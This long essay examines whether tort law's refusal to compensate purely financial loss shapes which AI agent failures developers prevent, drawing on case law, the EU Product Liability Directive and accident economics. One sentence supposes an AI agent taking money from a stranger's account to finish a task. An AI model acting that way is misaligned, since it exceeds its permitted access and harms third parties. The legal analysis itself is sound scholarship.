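# Does compensating physical but not purely financial harm shape which AI failures developers prevent?

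## Which losses does the law compensate when software fails?

Pure economic loss is money that someone loses without bodily injury or property damage. Courts in many countries refuse to make a careless company pay for it unless the person who lost the money had a contract or some other special tie with the company. The same courts readily order payment for a broken leg or a wrecked car. Lawyers call this family of rules the economic loss rule, and judges developed it in disputes over ships, bridges and power cables.

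The distinction between physical and purely financial harm is newly relevant because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software with little human involvement. They can pay bills, place trades, delete files and send messages, and their mistakes in these tasks mostly cause people to lose money or data. If developers are liable for injuries but not for lost money, they may have a reason to put more safety work into preventing failures that injure people than into preventing failures that lose them money. This is a hypothesis, and contracts, regulators and customers also influence developers. The distinction also has enough exceptions and varies enough between jurisdictions that nobody can guess its effect without first knowing which losses the law compensates.

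### One error, three losses

Suppose a facilities company uses an AI agent to manage an office block's electrical and computer systems. The company that built the agent is the developer, and the facilities company is the deployer. One evening the agent mistakes working equipment for equipment awaiting disposal and sends a single command to wipe it and shut it down. The lights go out on a staircase, and a visitor falls and breaks a hip. A storage server erases its disks, including the customer database of a design studio that rents server space from the landlord. The network connection drops, and a trading firm in the building cannot place an order that would have earned it $50,000. None of the three has a contract with the developer or the deployer.

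All three would look to tort, the body of civil wrongs outside contract for which a court can award damages. The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them from that kind of harm. They must then show that the defendant breached this duty and that the breach caused the loss. In English and American law, the economic loss rule mostly limits when a duty exists. Without a duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was.

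The visitor has an ordinary case and recovers medical costs, lost wages and compensation for pain if the developer or the deployer was careless. Lost wages do not count as a purely financial loss because they follow from an injury to the person claiming them. The trading firm would probably recover nothing in the United States, England or Germany, even though the command and the carelessness were the same.

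The studio's loss is harder to classify because courts have not settled whether erased data counts as damaged property. Its loss is informational, a term that covers data destroyed, corrupted, disclosed or made wrong. Dobbs (2006), in *An Introduction to Non-Statutory Economic Loss Claims*, describes a similar hypothetical case in which a businessman unknowingly emails a virus that destroys another firm's customer lists. Dobbs, a leading American authority on torts, treats the victim as having suffered no physical harm. On that view, the studio's loss is purely financial, like the trading firm's.

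Besides negligence, a victim can sue under strict liability, which holds a defendant responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. Product liability, the rules that make producers responsible for harm caused by defective products, is partly strict. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how the American rules developed. In the early twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* let people sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with, so a pedestrian hit by a defective car could sue the carmaker. By the 1960s, courts had added strict liability for goods that leave the factory flawed, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. For bad designs, most American courts now weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, which makes the test close to negligence. An agent that cannot tell live equipment from scrap would presumably be judged by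 this test.

Whether an AI agent is a "product" in American law is less clear. Courts have traditionally looked for something tangible and excluded services. Sharkey argues that the scale on which AI can cause harm justifies treating it as a product anyway. If courts accepted that argument, it would help the visitor much more than the trading firm, because product liability typically requires physical injury or property damage.

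### Strangers and their money

In the leading American case on strangers, *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), the owners of the steamship *Bjornefjord* hired a dry dock company to replace a broken propeller. According to Quimbee's account of the case, an employee of the dock carelessly dropped the new propeller during installation. Flint and others, who had chartered the ship, lost the use of it from 1 to 15 August 1917 while another was made, and they sued the dock. They won in both lower courts but lost in the US Supreme Court. The Court held that the dock had wronged the ship's owners, and that the charterers' contract with those owners did not give them a claim of their own.

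Under what Dobbs calls the stranger rule, a defendant owes no duty, with some qualifications, to protect the purely financial interests of people with whom it has no contract, undertaking or specific legal obligation. In his example, a truck driver carelessly knocks down a bridge and cuts off a shop from its customers. The bridge's owner can sue, but the shopkeeper cannot. Courts limit liability this way partly because they fear that financial harm spreads without any natural stopping point.

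The English case *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1973) shows how finely the rule can divide the losses from a single accident. Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied electricity to Spartan Steel's factory, and the power was off for about fourteen and a half hours. To stop the metal in the furnace from solidifying, workers had to add oxygen and pour it out, which lowered its value by £368. Spartan Steel would have made a profit of £400 on that melt. It could also have completed four more melts before the power came back, for a further profit of £1,767.

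The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 for the damaged metal and the £400 of profit on it, because that profit was lost through damage to Spartan Steel's own property. It refused the £1,767 because the metal for those four melts had not yet gone into the furnace and so was undamaged. The company recovered £768 out of £2,535, or about 30 per cent of its loss, although the contractors had caused all of it and anyone digging near a factory could have foreseen it. If the furnace had been empty when the shovel hit the cable, the company would have recovered nothing. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented and would have allowed the whole sum.

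The same reasoning applies to the office block. If the agent's command had burned out the trading firm's own computer, the firm could have claimed for the machine and, arguably, for the trades it would have placed. But the firm only lost its connection, so the missed $50,000 is a purely financial loss, like the loss on the four later melts, and the firm cannot recover it.

Whether the law compensates a financial loss can depend on who possessed the damaged property. In the UK Supreme Court's *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024), a negligent van driver hit a car that Lorna Armstead had hired. Her hire agreement required her to pay the hire company for the days the car was out of use, and she claimed that sum, £1,560, from the driver's insurer. Three lower courts rejected her claim. The Supreme Court unanimously found for her, because a hirer is entitled to possession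 of the car and her liability to the hire company followed from physical damage to it. Flint had also paid to use a vessel that someone else owned, but the owners of a time-chartered ship keep possession of it, and Flint recovered nothing.

Cloud computing probably puts most businesses closer to Flint. The design studio used a server that its landlord owned and possessed. If a court regards the erased disks as the only property in the case, the property damage claim belongs to the landlord.

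The scope of the American rule is disputed. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, found that the phrase "economic loss rule" or "economic loss doctrine" had appeared in American cases fewer than thirty times before 1985 and more than 5,000 times since, with meanings that varied by state. Farnsworth, the principal drafter of the American Law Institute's restatement of this part of the law, rejects any general presumption against recovery. He says there is no tort liability for financial loss from carelessness in negotiating or performing a contract, or for financial loss that results from injury to another person or damage to their property. He argues that courts should decide other cases individually, by asking whether the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract and whether liability would have no workable limit.

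An agent's mistakes can fall outside those categories more easily than a truck driver's. If the agent only closed a network connection, the trading firm lost money without damage to anyone's property. Dobbs's stranger rule would still defeat the firm's claim. Under Farnsworth's approach, a court would have to consider the claim, and the firm's prospects would depend a good deal on how many other firms had lost money through the same command.

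### Products that harm only themselves

A separate rule applies to people who buy a product that does not work. In Farnsworth's example, anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, but the buyer of a toaster that merely fails to toast has to rely on the contract. The rule goes back to *Seely v. White Motor Co.*, a 1965 California Supreme Court decision. The truck Seely bought for his haulage business bounced so violently that he could not use it properly. He recovered his payments and lost profits, but under the manufacturer's written warranty. Chief Justice Roger Traynor explained that strict liability in tort was meant for people injured by defective products, and that warranty law could cover a buyer's commercial losses.

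The US Supreme Court took the same position for maritime law in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). The companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines after defects damaged the turbines but nothing else, and nobody was hurt. The Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself. Farnsworth reports that every American state accepts the principle from *Seely*, often along with the *East River* rule on products that damage only themselves.

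A business whose AI bookkeeping agent keeps useless books therefore generally has a contract claim or no claim. That may be tolerable, since the business could have read the terms, asked for better ones or bought something else, whereas the trading firm on the fourth floor had no such chance.

### When courts do award lost money

Both rules have exceptions, and fraud is the clearest. Someone who lies to get another person's money has to pay it back, even if the lie caused no physical harm. The economic loss rule applies to carelessness and doesn't bar claims for most deliberate wrongs.

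Careless statements can also create liability when the speaker means the listener to rely on them. English law has accepted this since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which concerned a bank's reference for one of its customers. Farnsworth gives two examples that show the limit of this rule. In the first, a firm that wants you to buy its shares hires an accountant, who carelessly produces a glowing audit. You buy shares because of the audit, the firm collapses, and you can sue the accountant. In the second, a town hires a consultant to check your building work, and the consultant carelessly reports that the work is bad. You cannot sue over the cost of redoing it, because the report was for the town's benefit and you were never meant to rely on it. An AI system that gives a customer tailored financial advice might be treated like the accountant, but the rule would not cover an agent that sends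 a wrong command to a server, because the agent makes no statement to anyone.

The law also compensates purely financial losses in some special relationships. Clients can sue their lawyers and accountants for lost money, and in many places a person who misses an inheritance because a lawyer botched the will can sue even if they were never a client. Some American courts also make an exception for fishermen who lose their catch to pollution, although the fishermen do not own the fish.

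Dobbs adds two qualifications. The first is restitution, a claim for what the defendant gained. In his virus example, the infected message also copies the victim's customer lists into the sender's records, and the sender's profits from the next mailing double. The victim can claim that gain even though a claim for the loss might fail. The second is transferred loss, where a single loss moves from one person to another. An insurer that pays for a wrecked bridge has suffered only a financial loss, but it can sue the driver who wrecked it because the driver still pays only once. An employer who has to replace an injured worker does not qualify, because hiring and training costs are a different loss from the worker's own.

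Legislatures have also created rights to recover money under consumer, securities and data protection law, and the judge-made rule does not block a claimant who qualifies under one of these statutes. European data protection law, for instance, provides compensation for unlawful handling of personal data even if the victim lost no money. On the facts given, the trading firm fits none of these exceptions. Data protection law might partly cover the studio if its customers were private individuals, but it mainly protects the customers.

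### Four countries, two kinds of rule

England and the United States limit recovery for purely financial loss mainly through the duty of care. The UK Supreme Court repeated in *Armstead* that pure economic loss is normally irrecoverable in negligence. Germany reaches much the same result through its Civil Code. Section 823(1) lists the interests that a person must not carelessly violate: life, body, health, freedom, property and "other rights". The list does not include wealth as such, so a German claimant with a purely financial loss needs another basis for the claim, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, intentional harm contrary to good morals, or a contract between others that a court reads as also protecting the claimant.

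In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused a factory's claim for production lost when an excavator cut its power cable. In 1964 it allowed a claim by a poultry business whose incubator had stopped for the same reason, because the eggs inside had spoiled. The spoiled eggs were property damage, like the metal in the furnace in Spartan Steel.

French law, by contrast, treats purely financial loss like any other damage. Articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code require anyone whose fault or carelessness causes damage to another person to repair it, and they contain no list of protected interests. French judges limit liability by requiring that the loss be certain and follow directly from the fault, and where the claimant lost only a chance of profit, they award a fraction of that profit. In a well-known 1955 case, a court in Colmar let a football club recover for the death of a player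 in a road accident. In the American equivalent, which Farnsworth mentions, the owner of a hockey team could not recover for the loss of its goalkeeper. Since 2006 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has also allowed people outside a contract to rely on its breach if the breach caused them a loss.

The three losses from the office block would then come out roughly as follows, assuming that each claimant can prove carelessness.

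| Loss | United States | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's broken hip | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Studio's erased database | Unsettled | Unsettled | Arguable if the studio owned the disk, doubtful on a rented server | Recoverable if certain and direct |
| Trading firm's missed profit | Usually not recoverable | Not recoverable without an exception | Not recoverable without an exception | Possible, perhaps as a lost chance |

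A developer that sells the same agent in London and Paris is subject to both kinds of rule, so the premise that the law does not compensate financial loss is too simple.

### What the new European directive covers

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, will replace rules from 1985 for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the same date. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

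Article 4(1) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, lists AI systems as an example and covers software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Under recital 56, no contract term can limit or exclude the liability.

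That is a strong regime for the losses within it, and Article 6(1) keeps the list short:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Article 6(2) extends compensation to all material losses that result from these kinds of damage, including an injured person's lost income. According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability" under the directive. The exclusion of damage to the product itself is almost identical to the rule in *East River*.

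The directive's treatment of data is new and rather narrow. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and includes the cost of restoring them, but if the owner can restore everything from a backup for free, there may be no loss to compensate. The directive doesn't cover data leaks, which remain under data protection law. It also treats files differently from physical property, which is odd when both are used for the same purposes. A freelance photographer who uses one laptop for work and family life can claim for the laptop, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for work, but can't claim for files with the same mixed use. Recital 22 justifies this by the risk of litigation "in an excessive number of cases", a concern long raised about compensating financial loss.

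Under Article 5, only natural persons can claim. The visitor to the office block can therefore claim without proving carelessness, but the studio and the trading firm cannot claim under the directive because they are companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a report in the French trade press, says that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for injuries and destroyed private data, but not for lost money. Member states cannot add lost money to this liability, since Article 3 forbids them to go further than the directive within its scope. They can still compensate it under their other rules, as France does.

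The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 as a companion law, might have helped people with financial losses a little. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also describes it as procedural protection for plaintiffs. It would not have created a right to recover pure economic loss where national law had none. A French claimant who had lost only money could have used it, but a German one would usually have had no claim to bring.

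In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October. The Product Liability Directive has its own rules to help claimants with evidence and proof, so EU law still offers that help for injuries and private data, but not for ordinary negligence claims over lost money.

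*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was still divided in October 2026, with Socialist and Green members calling for new AI liability rules and the centre-right holding that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, though product liability already covers that case.

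### Embodied systems and physical harm

The legal line depends on whether the harm is physical, not on whether the system is a robot or car rather than a chatbot or software agent. An embodied system acts through a machine in the physical world, whereas physical harm means death, bodily injury or damage to tangible property. Either can occur without the other, as when the agent in the office block, which had no body, caused a visitor to break a hip.

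Chatbots can contribute to physical harm through text alone. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go forward. Sharkey had warned the year before that interactive AI makes it more likely that users will harm themselves and others. The European directive also supports such claims by covering psychological injury, but recital 13 provides that information is not a product, and defendants may well argue that a chatbot's words are information.

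Robots can also cause purely financial losses. A delivery robot that stalls across the entrance to a loading bay may cost a wholesaler a day's sales without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The wholesaler is in the same position as Dobbs's shopkeeper beyond the fallen bridge.

Because the law sorts losses by what happened to the victim, a test of whether it shapes safety work would do better to compare different losses from a single kind of system than to compare what companies spend on robots with what they spend on chatbots. For the agent in the office block, the test would compare how much effort its developer puts into preventing the fall on the stairs with how much it puts into preventing the missed trade.

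## Why do courts refuse to compensate purely financial loss?

Some of the reasons for the economic loss rule apply to ships and power cables but not to AI agents. Making a developer pay for the trading firm's missed $50,000 would do little good if the reasons hold in that case, but if they don't, the rule lets the developer avoid paying for a real harm that it might have prevented.

Scholars disagree about which reasons justify refusing compensation for purely financial loss. Bernstein's *Keep It Simple* (2006) examines five standard justifications and finds none completely convincing. Each justification has to be tested against claims from both an AI agent's user, who has a contract, and a stranger, who doesn't.

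### When one person's loss is another's gain

The most influential economic argument is based on the difference between what a victim loses and what society loses. *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort* (Gómez and Ruiz, 2002) traces it to a 1982 article by William Bishop. *Common-Law Economic Torts* (Posner, 2006) illustrates the argument with a builder's crane that falls on the pavement and blocks the entrance to a shop for several days. The shop loses its profits, but its customers buy from other shops, which earn more than usual.

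Suppose the shop loses $100,000 and its rivals gain $75,000. Society has lost only $25,000, perhaps because the rivals had to pay overtime and some customers gave up on buying. Suppose also that a better brace for the crane costs $5,000 and removes a one-in-ten chance of the accident. The brace saves society $2,500 on average, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth buying. A builder who owed the shop the full $100,000 would buy it anyway, to avoid an expected bill of $10,000.

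The argument therefore assumes that liability should lead people to take only precautions worth their cost to society, and that financial losses usually exceed the loss to society. Even if both assumptions are true, they do not quite justify paying the shop nothing, because a builder who owes nothing has no reason to buy even a $1,000 brace that would be worth its cost. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005), in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, define the social loss as everyone's losses minus everyone's gains, and would compensate victims for that part of their losses. Posner answers that the builder usually has to pay for some physical damage, such as the broken pavement, which preserves at least some deterrence.

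Some failures by AI agents are almost pure transfers. If a household's agent pays $3,000 of rent into the wrong account, the recipient is $3,000 richer, and society loses little more than the time it takes to sort out the mistake. Posner would still give the household a remedy. In the similar case of a lawyer who puts the wrong name in a will, he would make the unintended heir return the money, and make the lawyer pay if the money was gone. A mistaken purchase is only partly a transfer. If the agent orders 400 office chairs instead of 40, the seller's profit on the extra 360 is a transfer, but the work of making, delivering and returning them is a loss to society.

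On Bishop's argument, the design studio has a much better claim than the trading firm, even if a court classes both losses as purely financial. Whoever took the trade that the trading firm missed probably gained much of the $50,000. Nobody gained from the erasure of the studio's database, so the whole cost of rebuilding it is a loss to society.

Days of halted work fall somewhere in between. Posner notes that rivals can serve a closed shop's customers cheaply only if they have spare capacity, which most shops have outside peak periods such as Christmas. When one company's agent breaks down, its competitors can probably take its orders. But if they all use the same agent and one faulty update stops it everywhere, none of them can, and the social loss is close to the sum of the private losses. The argument against compensation is therefore weakest for failures of the most widely used systems.

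Gómez and Ruiz add that courts do not follow the argument consistently. A shop that closes because the crane has smashed its roof also loses sales to its rivals, yet courts compensate those lost profits because they follow from property damage. Applied strictly, the argument would probably also rule out compensating an injured worker for lost wages. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop qualified his points so heavily that their basic thrust could be unclear, and that he did not properly separate explaining the law from justifying it.

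Theft challenges the view that transfers do not matter, because the law punishes thieves and makes them pay even though their gain equals the owner's loss. Parisi and colleagues report that every European legal system in their comparison allows recovery for intentionally inflicted financial loss. Economists usually reply that theft wastes resources indirectly, because thieves put effort into stealing and owners spend money on locks. Posner adds that too much liability for deliberate wrongs does no harm, because anyone can avoid it by behaving well, whereas even people who try to be careful sometimes fall below the legal standard of care.

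These replies explain why the law treats a thief more harshly than a clumsy crane operator. They work less well for an AI agent that takes money from a stranger's account to finish a task, because the developer was at most careless, yet account holders will pay for better security much as they would after a theft. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Farnsworth gives the economic argument little weight because courts have not relied on it and also care about unjust transfers of wealth.

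### Losses with no obvious end

Courts have relied much more on the fear of unlimited liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court held that auditors who had failed to detect a company's false accounts did not owe damages for carelessness to the company's lenders, who had relied on the audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

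This fear rests on the observation that financial losses cause further financial losses. Dobbs imagines someone who loses money through another's carelessness and cannot pay a credit card bill. The card company raises its interest rates, and its other customers buy fewer hamburgers. All of these losses are foreseeable, so limiting liability to foreseeable losses would not exclude them. Posner adds that a company that cannot estimate its liability cannot work out how much to spend on precautions, or buy insurance at a sensible price. Farnsworth worries that such a company might give up useful activities. For example, a newspaper that had to pay everyone who relied on a misprinted share price might stop printing share prices.

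Critics accept that such cases exist but doubt that they are typical. Gómez and Ruiz note that many financial loss cases involve a single victim, and that courts already handle product and pollution cases with hundreds of claimants. Bernstein says that American courts have refused many claimants who could state exactly what they had lost. Parisi and colleagues share the concern about the cost of extra litigation, but disagree that large liability is unfair to someone who was only slightly careless. In their view, a company generally takes the right precautions only if it faces the full consequences of its actions.

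European decisions offer a rough test of whether courts refuse financial claims mainly because they fear a flood of them. If so, courts should be stricter about cut power cables, which can produce thousands of claimants, than about injuries to football stars, which usually produce one, the club. Parisi and colleagues compared thirteen legal systems and found the opposite tendency: six allow recovery in the cable cases, but only two for the loss of a star. They overstate the result by saying that a very large majority compensates in cable cases, since seven of the thirteen refuse. Still, the number of claimants does not easily explain the pattern.

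Liability between a developer and its user is fairly easy to predict. The developer knows who the user is, and it can limit how much the agent may spend and which files it may change. The loss may be large, but both sides can see its upper limit.

If an agent's logs list every payment, message and deletion, they identify the strangers whose accounts and files the agent touched, and when. Those victims would be much easier to define as a group than the businesses cut off by a fallen bridge, so a court could limit liability to them. The group would include the design studio, since the log would show the deletion of its database. It might not include the trading firm, because the log would show only that the agent had closed a connection, not who was about to use it.

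A log does not limit the amount, however. It cannot show what a deleted file was worth or how many of the studio's customers missed deadlines because of it. The developer or deployer also controls the log, so a stranger may need a court order to see it. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring will work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activities visible. But a reliable list of an agent's actions may be enough to decide who was harmed, even if nobody can explain why the agent took them.

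Farnsworth also defends the rule on the ground that someone else can usually sue. The owner of the bridge can sue the truck driver, and the threat of that claim gives drivers a reason to take care. Lawyers call such a person the best plaintiff. Farnsworth concedes that sometimes there isn't one, as when oil pollutes water that nobody owns, and that claims for damage to a public resource only partly make up for this. Software failures will often be like the oil spill. If an agent closes a connection without breaking any equipment, there may be no owner of damaged property who can sue, and deterrence then depends entirely on claims by people who have lost only money.

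### What a contract could have settled

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* summarizes judge-made law, and American courts often follow it. Farnsworth explains that under the restatement, anyone who creates a risk of physical harm has a general duty to take care, but a duty to avoid causing financial loss needs a specific justification. The restatement uses the name "economic loss rule" only for the bar on claims between the parties to a contract, where Farnsworth thinks the case for keeping tort law out is strongest.

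Farnsworth's first reason is that most purely financial losses arise from a transaction the victim chose to enter, such as buying a house or making an investment, so the victim had a chance to consider the risk beforehand. Some buyers would rather insure or investigate more thoroughly than pay the seller a higher price for accepting the risk. A contract can record that choice, and a later tort claim would undo it. In one of his examples, a seller carelessly assures a buyer that a house's septic system works, and the buyer discovers the problem after the contractual deadline for complaints has passed. Letting the buyer sue in tort would allow them to bypass the deadline they had agreed to.

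This reasoning raises a puzzle about products, because the law does not let a carmaker disclaim liability for injuries, however clearly the contract is worded. Courts assume that ordinary buyers know too little about the danger to make a fair bargain. Geistfeld (2016), in *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law*, asks why the same buyers should be able to bargain over lost money. In simplified notation, the ordinary duty requires a manufacturer to take a precaution when

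B < P₁ × H

where B is the cost of the precaution, H is the cost of a physical injury, including pain and lost wages, and P₁ is the chance of that injury without the precaution. If the duty also covered purely financial loss, the test would become

B < P₁ × H + P₂ × M

where M is the financial loss and P₂ is its chance of happening on its own. Suppose a precaution costs $30 for each product and prevents an average of $20 in injuries and $15 in purely financial losses. The first test does not require it, because $30 is more than $20. The second does, because $30 is less than $35.

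Geistfeld accepts that the second test would sometimes require safer products, but argues that tort law can usually leave M to the buyer. The duty in the first test already protects buyers from unreasonable physical danger, so they need to consider only the financial risk, which they often understand better than the manufacturer does. For example, a recording device might be used for an ordinary conversation or for a musical performance that could earn a fortune. The person recording the performance knows what a failure would cost and can bring a spare. Geistfeld thinks this holds for consumers as well as companies.

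An AI agent that only keeps books or trades shares does not fit this reasoning well. It poses almost no risk of injury, so P₁ is close to zero. Under the first test, its developer therefore has hardly any reason to remove defects that users cannot see. A user knows how much money is in the account but has little idea how often the agent will misread an invoice. Geistfeld recognises the same problem with lawyers and other professionals, whose work threatens no physical harm and whose clients cannot judge its quality. He therefore accepts that these clients should be able to sue in tort for lost money.

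Whether the exception for professionals should cover an AI agent depends on which explanation of the exception is correct. Farnsworth bases it partly on licences and professional codes of conduct, which show that society does not leave the quality of the work entirely to contract. An AI agent normally has no licence. If Geistfeld is right that the exception exists because the client cannot judge the work, the licence doesn't matter, and a household that lets an agent manage its savings has about as strong a case as a lawyer's client. A bank that tests the agent for six months before negotiating its terms has a much weaker case.

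Geistfeld would also make an exception for money that buyers spend to avoid injury. In his example, owners discover that their car seats may collapse in a crash and pay for repairs before anyone is hurt. Under *East River* the repair bill is a purely financial loss. Geistfeld would let the owners recover it because they could not have bargained over the hidden danger, just as they could not have bargained over the injury itself. If the facilities company had discovered in time that its agent might turn off the staircase lights and paid engineers to fix it, the same reasoning would support a claim against the developer.

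Bystanders, unlike buyers, have no chance to negotiate. Geistfeld says his argument does not apply to them, since a buyer bargaining over safety will not necessarily consider their interests. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in the *Solicitors Journal*, makes the same point about AI agents: companies can allocate the risk among themselves, but this is less useful to victims outside the contract.

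Some defenders reply that strangers can protect themselves through other contracts. Gómez and Ruiz illustrate the theory with a cut telephone cable. Customers would agree with the telephone company on compensation for interruptions, or on a lower price, and the company would recover that cost from whoever cut the cable. The trading firm could in principle make such an agreement with its landlord. Gómez and Ruiz find the idea unrealistic where companies use the same standard terms for all customers. A small tenant is also unlikely to persuade a landlord to rewrite a lease over the risk that an AI agent will shut down the network.

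### Insurance and the priority of bodily safety

Victims may also be better able to insure against financial loss than those who cause it. In Posner's example, the shop knows its sales, its stock and its customers' habits, and can buy insurance against losing business for any reason. The crane company knows none of this about the shops it might block. Insurance is valuable because most people would pay $20 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, even though the average loss is only $10. Geistfeld adds that insurance money can fully replace lost profit but not a lost leg.

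But this insurance may not exist in the form the argument requires. Geistfeld himself cites a description of standard business-interruption policies that require physical damage to the policyholder's insured property. Such a policy would cover a firm if the agent burned out its computer, but not if the agent only closed its connection. Insurance would then be missing in the same cases where tort law denies compensation. Gómez and Ruiz also object that insurance should decide who pays only if liability would not improve precaution, because a victim's policy gives the person who caused the loss no reason to be more careful.

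In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers of AI systems should pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. Such accidents are mostly independent of one another, so a company can insure against them and include the cost in its price. Logue would treat financial advice differently because a market crash hurts many people at once, and a developer that had to cover those losses would be insuring against something it cannot control.

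But this does not excuse a developer whose agent carries out an instruction wrongly. Logue would apply strict liability to failures of execution, where the developer may well be able to prevent the loss most cheaply. Buying 1,000 shares when told to buy 100 is a failure of execution, whereas buying a share that later falls exposes the user to the market. Most of the failures in the office block are closer to failures of execution. These can also be correlated, however, if a single update introduces the same mistake into thousands of copies, and then the developer may have trouble insuring too.

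The English scholar Tony Weir made a simpler, moral argument that people matter more than things and things more than money, and that the law should give more protection to the more important interests. Courts and budgets are limited, so they should concentrate on harms that money cannot put right. Dobbs makes a related argument about freedom. Someone who repairs a ship must be careful with the ship, but perhaps should not also have to consider the profits of everyone who might hire it. People legitimately harm each other's finances every day, for example by opening a competing shop, so a general duty to protect strangers' money would be far more intrusive than a duty not to injure them.

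Critics mostly accept that bodily safety matters more than money, but they argue that this does not justify the law's distinction between physical and purely financial harm. Bernstein asks why, if people matter more than money, a dented car should qualify for compensation at all. Gómez and Ruiz compare two workers who each lose a month's wages, one through a minor injury and the other because someone carelessly destroyed the workplace. The wages matter equally to both, but the usual rule lets only the first recover them. Farnsworth calls the thought that "it's only money" mostly nonsense, because money stands for its owner's time, choices and opportunities, and losing a great deal of it can be worse than a small injury.

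Parisi and colleagues question the premise about limited resources. They know of no evidence that claims for lost money crowd out more deserving ones, and France and Belgium start from a presumption that such losses are recoverable. The moral argument seems a sound reason for a developer to fix the staircase lights before the trading connection, whoever the victims are, but it is a poor reason for ignoring the loss of a stranger's savings.

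### Which reasons survive for AI agents

American courts do not usually ask whether these reasons apply to the particular stranger who is suing. Farnsworth describes the bar on claims for losses caused by damage to someone else's property as deliberately inflexible, since a clear rule makes outcomes easier to predict. Bernstein thinks simplicity is the real explanation for the whole doctrine, because ordinary jurors must be able to understand tort law and claims for lost money are often hard to follow. On either view, the rule will sometimes block claims even when the reasons for it do not apply.

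The justifications are most convincing for a large company that negotiates the terms of an agent for its own operations. It can test the system, it knows what a failure would cost, and it can demand a guarantee or buy insurance. They are also fairly convincing for indirect losses, such as those of a supplier that sells less because the trading firm had a bad month. Such victims are hard to count and their rivals may have gained, although the supplier had no more chance to bargain with the developer than any other stranger.

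The case for refusing compensation is less clear when a household uses an AI agent on standard terms. The household's loss is limited and easy to trace, so the fear of endless liability does not apply. The answer depends on whether the household could have understood the risk it accepted, which is doubtful when the agent has access to all of the household's savings.

These justifications mostly don't apply when an AI agent destroys a stranger's records or empties a stranger's account. A court can identify the victim from the agent's log, the victim never agreed to any terms, and nobody gains when records are destroyed. The owner of the records should perhaps have kept a backup, but that is a reason to reduce the damages rather than reject the claim.

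A failure that stops thousands of businesses at once is the most difficult case, because the justifications conflict. If competitors all depend on the same agent, few can profit from the others' trouble, so most of the loss is a real loss to society and the economic argument favours liability. But Cardozo's warning also applies, because the developer could hardly have estimated the total in advance and paying it might bankrupt the company.

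## Would a gap in liability pull safety work toward physical failures?

Denying strangers compensation for purely financial losses can change which failures developers prevent only if liability affects what they spend on safety. In economists' standard theory, it does, and this gap in liability could pull safety work strongly toward physical failures or hardly at all, depending on whether different kinds of safety work compete for the same resources.

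### How liability sets a safety budget

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains the theory with accidents that only the person causing them can prevent, such as an aeroplane crashing into a building. In one example, an accident costs its victims 100 and has a 15 per cent chance of happening if the firm takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10 per cent. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 per cent. The first 3 spent on care prevents an average loss of 5, but the next 3 prevents only 2. Moderate care is best for society because the cost of care plus the average loss from accidents is 13, compared with 15 for no care and 14 for high care.

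A firm that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to take care. Under strict liability the firm pays for the accidents as well as the care, so the cheapest choice for society is also the cheapest for the firm. If x is spending on safety, p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending and h is the harm, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × h

It keeps spending until the last dollar of safety saves it one dollar of expected liability.

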